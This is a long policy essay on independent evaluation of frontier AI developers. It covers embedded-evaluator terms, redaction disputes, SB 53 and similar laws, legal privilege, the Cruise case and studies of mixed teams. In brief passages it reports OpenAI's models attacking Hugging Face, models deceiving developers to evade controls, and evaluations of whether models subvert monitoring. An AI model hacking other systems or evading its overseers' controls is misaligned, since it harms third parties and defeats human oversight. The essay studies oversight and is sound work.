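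Her objection to checking claims resembles Leveson's objection to safety cases. If the company writes the claims, it also decides where the evaluator looks, and the claims won't cover dangers the company hasn't thought of. Apollo Research can reply that a specific claim gives the evaluator something definite to refute, while an open investigation can end with an interesting report but no verdict. A team could spend most of its time on the developer's claims and keep some for investigating whatever seems wrong once it is inside the company.

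### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Within days the AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with standards for outside evaluation, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise, give them the access of highly privileged employees, and let them speak directly to the board. It also says that evaluators should control their own text and shouldn't take payment that depends on their findings, and that companies should protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits, and redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Some signatories work for evaluators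 that would get this access, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they also know which restrictions hinder evaluation.

In October, Anthropic announced terms that give a team from METR employee-like access and let it publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic also supplied equipment and workspace. Other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. The lack of a veto is a real change from the terms that applied to Jurkovic and colleagues, which allowed Anthropic to block their review or cut any part of it, although it did neither.

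OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. METR, for example, will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run but can't investigate anything outside it in this phase.

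The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with METR and the OpenAI pilot that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, in an arrangement meant to continue | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
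| Scope | Safety practices, incidents and the alignment of models and training, as Amodei described the role in September | Four claims about whether models subvert controls and whether anyone would notice |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research publishes two reports; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo Research can explain the effect on its conclusions |

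OpenAI has added a condition that Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report that it declined. The condition protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but talking to engineers is one of the main reasons for evaluators to work on site. If an engineer mentions over lunch that the scoring rule counted two partial successes as failures, the evaluator has to find a log that shows this or ask OpenAI to confirm something it may not like.

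Redaction has already caused a dispute at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced its terms. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, tell readers that the evidence was missing, and list what it could and couldn't discuss.

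Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text on 27 November, and the company refused on 4 December. Writing on the company's behalf, White (2026) conceded in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for withholding something from the public does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

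Byrne has the stronger argument, since a confidential copy would address most of the commercial concern. The dispute also shows a gap in the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, which allow redaction to protect critical intellectual property. The evidence that best shows how fast a company is improving its models may also be what its competitors would most like to have. Anthropic could redact that evidence, meet the condition, and still leave the public relying on METR's word. Cotra wants readers to be able to form their own view of the evidence, which they can't do in this case.

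### Whether an evaluator can be independent

Some critics think better terms wouldn't solve the problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and Gyges suspects that METR would have to as well under the same rules.

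METR partly addresses this concern. It takes donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It has also criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, and in November it told readers how much Anthropic had cut. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host would probably have written something gentler. However, AI companies have given METR model access and free use, which it needs for both its research and its evaluations, so a company could hurt METR by withdrawing these even if it had never paid METR.

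The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic strengthened the arrangement a month after Gyges wrote, by giving up its veto over METR's risk assessments. But Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and METR can't stop a release. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a government that can punish a bank, and the bank can't remove them. METR can publish its assessments, which may be enough to embarrass a company that cares about its reputation.

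Some of the other evaluators have closer business or research ties to OpenAI. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like a contract job. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated. That rule doesn't cover intellectual ties, and Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, the subject it will now assess. Its staff learned things from that work that few other outsiders know, but they may also have picked up OpenAI's way of looking at the problem.

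Evaluators find it hard to gain the knowledge they need without giving up some of their distance from the company. Those who keep their distance lack context and depend on the company to tell them what they are looking at. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had to ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing. Collins needed years among physicists to learn whom to believe, and an evaluator who wants the same judgement has to spend time with the engineers.

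People who spend that time may stop objecting. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, examined how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff, some of whom worked inside the banks, were too deferential to them. One person told him that this deference began to show after only three weeks. The supervisors had legal authority that METR lacks, but they still wanted to get along with the bank employees they worked beside.

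Companies and evaluators can reduce this risk by rotating staff and by having a second organisation check the first one's work. Evaluators can also publish their disagreements with each other, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. A drawback of rotation is that each newcomer has to learn the systems. Charnock and colleagues also note that few organisations are qualified to do this work, so a company that wanted a new evaluator every year might soon run out of qualified candidates.

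Even a fully independent evaluator can check the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. Of the 391 employers that Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked for *Null Compliance*, only 18 had posted an audit.

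An auditor with similarly narrow instructions could approve the network test. Even if she had no ties to the company and made no mistakes, she might have no reason to ask whether the model could help a skilled criminal work faster, which is the hazard missing from the small safety case.

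## The dispute over what legal staff do to an assessment

One of the company's lawyers has probably read an assessment before an auditor or a customer sees it. People disagree about whether legal review makes the document more accurate. Some think the threat of a penalty makes a company check each sentence against its evidence, and that lawyers make sure it does. Others think lawyers protect a company mainly by limiting what its staff write down and whom they tell. Much of the evidence for either view comes from outside AI.

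### Three state laws on what developers may say

California's SB 53 came first, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025 and in effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Most of its duties fall on large developers, those that train the most powerful models and had revenue of more than $500 million the year before, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

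The most important provision for a lawyer reviewing a draft bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from the company's models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban doesn't cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely believed a careless claim could still be liable.

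The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the ban and the exception almost word for word. The law firm Wiley gives the act's dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as modelled largely on the other two laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois goes further by making developers hire an independent auditor every year. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* lists the law's penalties.

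| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
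| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. Late changes to SB 53 cut the fine from $10 million to $1 million and included the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums also fell, from $10 million and $30 million. Lawyers probably worry less about the fine than about a public finding that the company misled people about a catastrophe.

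### Checking a sentence against its evidence

In the network example, the policy analyst wrote, "The model cannot do this." A lawyer can't decide from that sentence alone whether it could mislead anyone, so she asks for the log, the number of attempts and any contrary results. The last request turns up the internal memo about two partial successes.

The lawyer has to remove "cannot", but she also has to avoid the usual replacement, "We found no evidence that it can", because a literally true sentence can mislead if it omits important facts. She might end up with "The model failed to take over the network in 60 attempts, but got part of the way in two", which is easier to defend than either of the others and more informative.

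Other areas of law have produced this habit. Lawyers working on a share sale commonly ask for a document supporting each factual statement in the draft prospectus, because directors and underwriters sued over a false statement can defend themselves by proving that they investigated it reasonably. Advertisers in the United States need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of never having tested whether its "robot lawyer" service was as good as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Running the test or dropping the claim would have avoided the problem and left customers better informed.

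SB 53 may have a weaker effect. A lawyer could argue that a sentence about one network isn't about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Some critics also worry that a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to talk less about catastrophe. That worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. But a large developer must address catastrophic risk in its report on a new model, although the law requires only summaries and doesn't specify how detailed they must be.

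The good-faith exception protects a company from a penalty when its engineers make an honest mistake about a hard question. Without it, the company's lawyers would have good reason to cut every firm judgement. The exception is less of a loophole than it looks, because the company has to be able to prove that its belief was reasonable, which is difficult if its staff didn't keep the logs.

The law also limits what the company can cut from documents it publishes under SB 53. The company may redact them only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Embarrassment and legal privilege are not listed as grounds for redaction. But these rules don't require an engineer to record the two partial successes at all.

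### Eleven months of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a trade. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and in return developers disclose evidence that public bodies can check. The report is mainly a guide to implementing the law, so it is more useful for understanding how SB 53 should work than as evidence of how it has changed assessments. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives reports under the law.

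Singer and colleagues think the checking half is unfinished. They want California to become better able to evaluate models and to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. A year earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained more bluntly in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

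In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Anyone can make this kind of check by comparing a company's promises with what it has posted online, but it would not have revealed the two partial successes. A company's easiest defence is to promise less next time, which is unhelpful. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

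SB 53 also didn't cover the most serious incident of its first year, the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions help explain why. Three of the four kinds of incident that a developer must report involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An alarming break-in at another company can fall outside all four.

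Developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, but those summaries are confidential. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly incident statistics with names removed, but outsiders won't be able to tell from them whether any company's wording has become more careful.

### What lawyers did to reports on cyberattacks

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from hacked companies. A hacked company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the forensic firm that works out what happened. This helps the company claim legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers, and work done for them, out of court. Without privilege, customers who sue could demand the firm's report and learn what the company did wrong.

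Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others in the business. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted their contact with the client's staff, and kept the investigators' conclusions from most of the people who ran the network. Some investigators wrote no final report. Lawyers also preferred forensic firms that didn't already know the client's systems, because a court is more likely to see an existing supplier's report as ordinary business.

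Each of these steps makes sense to someone preparing for a lawsuit, but together they may keep an engineer who has to fix the network from ever learning how the attackers got in.

The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that some lawyers told the researchers they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for instance in red. This finding is especially relevant to AI because it concerns assessments made before anything has gone wrong. In the small safety case, the equivalent would be a lawyer asking the author to delete the row with the empty cell.

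The same three researchers and a fourth published a companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), based on 69 interviews, data on which firms work together, and a workshop where practitioners could challenge the results. They too found lawyers advising investigators against formal reports, but the overlap in authors makes this weaker than an independent confirmation. Neither study measured how many clients were attacked again because of missing advice, so the harm to security is a reasonable inference from what people said about their work.

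Courts have given lawyers reasons to be this cautious. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a large data breach, although its law firm had directed the work. The bank already had a contract with the forensic firm for similar services, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, still warns clients that courts may take wide distribution as a sign that a report served a business purpose. Telling more people about a weakness therefore makes it more likely that someone suing the company will read about it.

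A lawyer quoted in Risky Business' *Surprise Capital One court decision spells trouble for incident response* defends privilege on the grounds that it gives a company "a protected space" to look for the root cause, even if fewer people take part. An engineer may well be franker when she knows that her first guess won't be read out in court. But this defence works only if the company then finds the cause and tells the people who can fix it, and the interviews suggest that lawyers often restrict both steps.

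### Whether this carries over to AI tests

Schwarcz and colleagues didn't study AI developers, so their findings don't prove that lawyers weaken AI tests. Law firms do offer to run or oversee AI testing under privilege, which is evidence that companies want the protection, but not of what happens to the results.

The ordinary tests behind a system card are probably hard to protect. According to Debevoise, courts look at who hired the testers and whether the work differs meaningfully from the company's ordinary business. A developer tests every new model, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results. A judge would have little reason to think the company ran those tests to get legal advice.

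Privilege is more plausible for an extra investigation after a scare. If a customer reports that the model broke into a network, a lawyer might hire a specialist to repeat the attack and report only to her. That test could be the most informative the company ever commissions, because it starts from a known failure, but the engineers who wrote the original assessment might never see the results.

Privilege also covers less than people tend to think, because it protects what someone told the lawyer but not the underlying facts. If the company's lawyer has a privileged memo about the two partial successes, an opponent in court usually can't read the memo but can still ask the engineer under oath what the model did. A lawyer who persuades the engineer not to record the partial successes does much more harm to the assessment's accuracy than one who keeps the memo privileged, because even an honest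 engineer may have forgotten them two years later.

### When courts accept the paperwork

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a reason to doubt that better laws would be enough. She studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Companies created anti-discrimination policies, special offices and complaint procedures, partly to show that they took the law seriously. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures from firm to firm until they looked like the normal way to comply.

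Judges then began to treat the structures as evidence of compliance. Edelman and four colleagues tested this in 2011 on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly accepted a structure without asking whether it worked. Judges were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power, and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates shape what the law means.

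SB 53 reaches that point sooner, because a developer writes its own framework and the law then penalises the developer for departing from it. The exception for reasonable statements could work similarly. If every large developer writes "We found no evidence that it can", a judge who has never seen a test log may decide that is how a reasonable company writes. Edelman's second condition also applies, because a judge can't observe a model's true success rate any more easily than an employer's motives.

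Her theory is a warning rather than a prediction, though. Judges built up their habits in discrimination cases over decades, while SB 53 is less than a year old. Visible structures can also have real effects. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and found that diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management, whereas making particular people responsible for the result did considerably more. A developer could similarly make a named person responsible for comparing each published claim with the logs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly gives anyone that job.

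### What Cruise told its regulators

Lawyers can know the important fact, hide no document, and still leave regulators uninformed, as happened after a robotaxi crash in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car moved because its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

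Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). It found that more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the next day, including senior leaders, lawyers, government-affairs staff and members of the team that investigated crashes. The equivalent in an AI assessment would be that everyone who needed the engineers' finding to write accurately already had it.

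Cruise's representatives planned to play officials a 45-second video of the whole accident and let them draw their own conclusions. Poor internet connections disrupted the video, and officials at some meetings probably never clearly saw the car dragging the pedestrian. The representatives didn't point it out and assumed that officials would ask about anything that worried them. Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response* quotes Quinn Emanuel, which called it "a fundamentally flawed approach" to treat a video as a substitute for telling regulators the relevant facts.

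Cruise also left the dragging out of the two written reports it had to file with the federal road safety agency, one within a day of the crash and the other after ten days. A bad connection can't explain those omissions. Its statements to journalists left out the dragging too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information.

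The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff had not meant to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Prosecutors later took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The two conclusions are difficult to reconcile. Cruise may have admitted more than it believed in order to end the criminal case, or Quinn Emanuel may have been lenient because Cruise was paying for its report.

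| Authority | Penalty | When |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million | September 2024 |
| Department of Justice | $500,000 | November 2024 |

Cruise had first offered the California commission $75,000 in a dispute that could have cost it $1.5 million, Fortune (2024) reported. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which General Motors could easily afford. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, because it couldn't run driverless taxis in its main market without a permit. SB 53 doesn't give California's Attorney General a comparable power to suspend a model.

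A long appendix to a risk report can leave readers uninformed in the same way Cruise's video did. A developer could publish the transcript of every attempt, including the two that partly succeeded, and tell itself that it had disclosed everything. Readers who didn't open the right transcript would miss the partial successes, just as the officials with the bad connection missed what the video showed. A lawyer who checks only whether each sentence is true won't catch this. She also has to ask which fact the reader would be angry to discover later, and whether the document states it in words.

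Lawyers also deserve some credit in the Cruise case. A law firm wrote the fullest public account of the company's failure, and Cruise released all 195 pages, as Smart Cities Dive noted. The investigators could reconstruct the night because employees had sent each other so many messages about it. They would have found much less if a lawyer had told employees that night to stop writing.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

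Companies can also restrict evidence by disciplining people who share it. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

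OpenAI answered the next day. As Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't give details.

The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.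 The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, particularly if the rule is unclear about what an invited evaluator may hear. OpenAI also has good reason to enforce such rules, because a company that can't trust its staff with sensitive material will show it to fewer of them.

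Whoever is right, an engineer who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over talking to outsiders may wait for written permission before she tells METR about the two partial successes. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule, for example that staff may answer an approved evaluator's questions about any test within the agreed scope.

California's whistleblower rules offer limited help. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe they are revealing either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*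 that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and the Legislature's analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. Other California laws may still cover people whom SB 53 leaves out.

### Telling the two kinds of legal work apart

The two views mostly describe different tasks, and the same lawyer may do both. She makes the assessment more accurate when she asks for the log behind a claim, compares the public version with the private one, or checks whether the company kept the commitments in its framework. She can do this without knowing how to run a test, as long as the engineers give her the bad results as well as the good ones.

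A lawyer makes an assessment less accurate when she tells an engineer not to record a result, keeps a finding from the people who could act on it, or replaces a specific sentence with a vague one because the vague one is harder to disprove. These actions protect the company in a lawsuit by keeping information from someone. Sometimes that person is an opponent in court, but in the breach cases it was often the client's own staff.

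Redaction doesn't belong wholly to either group. A developer shouldn't publish instructions for breaking into a hospital just to prove that its test was realistic. Omitting them deprives the reader of that evidence, but if the company marks and explains the gap, as Anthropic had to do with METR's October report, the reader knows to be less confident. Deleting a result without marking the gap does more damage, because the remaining text looks complete.

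A company can keep most of the benefit by settling the order of work in advance. The engineers record every attempt, including partial successes, before any lawyer sees the results, and those records stay outside privilege as ordinary business documents. The lawyer can then give confidential advice about what the company should do, which privilege is meant to protect. If she wants to change a technical sentence, she writes down her reason, and the engineer has to confirm that the new wording still matches the records. The company would have more documents to hand over if someone sued, and its lawyers would be right to warn the chief executive about that. But it would also have the evidence it needs to defend a claim as reasonable under SB 53.

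## What studies of mixed teams have found

Researchers have interviewed, observed and occasionally tested teams that combine technical staff with other professions. Their work gives some idea of whether closer cooperation changes what a team finds or only makes the work go more smoothly. For example, if engineers record every result and confirm every change a lawyer makes, a company may have fewer disputes over wording without necessarily making its assessment more accurate. Most of the people studied don't work at companies that build the most capable AI models. Few of the studies checked whether a team was right; most measured how many problems it listed or what its members thought of the process.

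### A tool for passing on a design

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test, an experiment reported in *AI LEGO*. They first interviewed eight people who had built AI products in mixed teams: four developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight thought a technical person should draft the plan for a new system, to keep it feasible. Five said communication often broke down when the plan reached colleagues without technical training.

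Wu and colleagues then built a web tool, also called AI LEGO, to serve as a boundary object, as specimens did at the Berkeley museum. A developer describes each stage of a project in a separate block, from the problem the system should solve to how the company will collect feedback. A product manager or designer then answers a question about each block, such as whether the performance measures are good enough to judge success. In the full version, reviewers can also describe people the system might affect, and a language model describes how those people might react to the plan.

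The experiment had 18 participants in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer who didn't know one another. The developer wrote plans for three AI systems, using a different tool for each. One of the tools, included for comparison, was an ordinary Google document with a Microsoft worksheet for identifying harms. The product manager and the designer then reviewed the plans separately, spending about 15 minutes on each, and listed design choices that could cause harm.

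| Tool | Average number of harms a reviewer listed | Median likelihood rating, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with a worksheet | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO with questions about each stage | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with questions and simulated people | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the authors rated the harms without knowing which tool the reviewer had used. They rated the harms found with AI LEGO as more likely than those found with Google Docs, but not more severe. Before they discussed their ratings, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

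The reviewers listed almost three times as many harms with the full tool, and the higher likelihood ratings suggest they weren't just adding implausible harms to lengthen their lists. But the members of a team never talked to each other, so the experiment didn't test whether they would do better together. It is good evidence that a clearer document and better questions help people who review a plan alone.

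In the network example, the question about performance measures might have led the policy lead to ask why a multiple-choice quiz was used in place of a break-in. A simulated thief might have reminded her that thieves would turn off the customer filters. She still wouldn't have learned about the two partial successes, because the engineers left them out of the document she was reading.

A longer list of harms isn't necessarily more accurate. One designer worried about relying on the simulated people, saying "I don't know the truth or the priority" of the harms without doing her own research. AI LEGO used GPT-4, and today's models could produce far longer lists, so the number of harms a team lists is becoming a worse measure of how well it has thought.

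Wu and colleagues relied on two people's judgement of what was likely. A better measure would have been whether each reviewer predicted what actually went wrong. They could have scored this because they adapted their scenarios from real incidents and chose participants who hadn't heard of those incidents.

Researchers could test accuracy more directly by planting known flaws in an assessment and counting how many each team finds and how many false alarms it raises. But if specialists working separately found a particular flaw 60% of the time and pairs working together found it 80% of the time, an experiment would need about 80 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Planting several flaws in each document would reduce that number, but six teams would still be far too few.

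### Lawyers ask about a translation tool

None of the participants in the AI LEGO experiment was a lawyer. For *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten American lawyers over two years to find out what lawyers need to know about a medical AI tool. Two helped design the study and interpret the results. The other eight wrote legal memos on invented cases and then discussed them in 15-minute interviews.

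In one case, a doctor uses an AI tool to translate a message to a patient. The tool is supposed to remove private health information before it sends the text to an outside language model, but it doesn't. The lawyers had to say who might sue whom, how they would defend the doctor, and which missing facts could change the outcome. The table lists the main facts they wanted and who was most likely to have them.

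| What the lawyers wanted to know | Why it mattered | Who would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Did the hospital require the tool, or did the doctor choose it? | A doctor who chose it must take more care to understand it | Hospital and doctor |
| Does the tool record a patient's voice or image? | Some state laws may require the doctor to tell the patient | Engineers and doctor |
| Has the patient already agreed to this use of the data? | Without consent, the patient may have a claim against the doctor | Hospital and doctor |
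| Where do the data go, and who can obtain them? | The hospital is responsible for leaks if its contract with the supplier doesn't cover this | Engineers and supplier |
| How does the tool compare with a human translator? | Translation errors could harm a patient's health | Engineers |
| Do the error measures correspond to harms the law recognises? | The hospital could notice such a harm early and write a standard into the contract | Engineers and lawyers together |

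The last row is the best sign that lawyers can change the evidence in an assessment as well as its wording. A single accuracy score might count a mistranslated greeting and a mistranslated dose as one error each. Mansi and colleagues recommend measuring errors separately by severity, or giving more weight to those that could affect a patient's health. Engineers can collect the right data if they learn this before a test, but a lawyer who sees only the results can do no more than ask for a caveat.

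The lawyers' questions also depended on earlier answers. If the hospital required the tool, for instance, the lawyers had less reason to ask how carefully the doctor had looked into it. A company therefore can't collect everything its lawyers need on one fixed form. In the network example, a lawyer who learned of the two partial successes would next ask how far those attempts got, and whether the engineers had chosen the scoring rule before or after seeing them.

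The lawyers in this study wanted more facts on record, while those in the data-breach studies often kept investigators from writing things down. This may be because the lawyers in this study had no real client to protect. Nobody checked their memos against the outcome of a real lawsuit, and no hospital tried the recommendations.

Mansi and colleagues also acknowledge that this method covers only harms the law recognises. In the translation case, the lawyers thought a patient would find it very hard to win a claim, and they mainly advised patients to refuse the tool. An assessment based only on lawyers' questions could rate a risk as low because the victims would lose in court.

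### Safety cases in nine hospitals

The people in these two studies worked on invented or adapted cases. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied hospital staff who had to write real safety cases about their own work. Nine British hospital sites took part in the Safer Clinical Systems programme between 2011 and 2016. At each site, a team from several professions chose one part of patient care, such as prescribing in an emergency admissions unit. The team looked for hazards, tried to reduce them, and wrote a safety case for the hospital's executives and board.

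The teams used methods from more hazardous industries. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of 42 safety measures that teams in the programme planned at four hospitals, names two of these methods. In hierarchical task analysis, staff break a job into smaller and smaller steps. In failure modes and effects analysis, they ask how each step could go wrong and what would happen if it did.

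Liberati and colleagues drew on 143 interviews and analysed the teams' 13 safety cases. Eleven of the safety cases reported the number of hazards, with a median of 22 and a maximum of 99. Some participants were surprised by what they learned, and one said that even people who had spent years in a hospital discovered that colleagues did things they hadn't known about. The work therefore changed what the hospital teams knew, but the study had no comparison group, and some executives thought their existing list of risks served much the same purpose.

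The teams were much worse at judging what their findings meant. None of the 13 safety cases clearly claimed that the care was safe and backed that claim with a strong argument. No team explicitly discussed whether it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, though the programme expected teams to explain this. Some listed what they had done instead of saying how safe the care now was. An AI company could do the same by writing "We ran 60 attempts, consulted outside experts and tested our filters" instead of judging the risk.

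Lack of skill was part of the problem. In the industries that developed these methods, trained safety engineers design the protections, whereas the hospital teams were learning the methods while doing their normal jobs. They had trouble deciding where the part of the system they were studying began and ended, and which evidence to include in the document. Even the sites that had been through one round with training and support found the writing difficult in the next.

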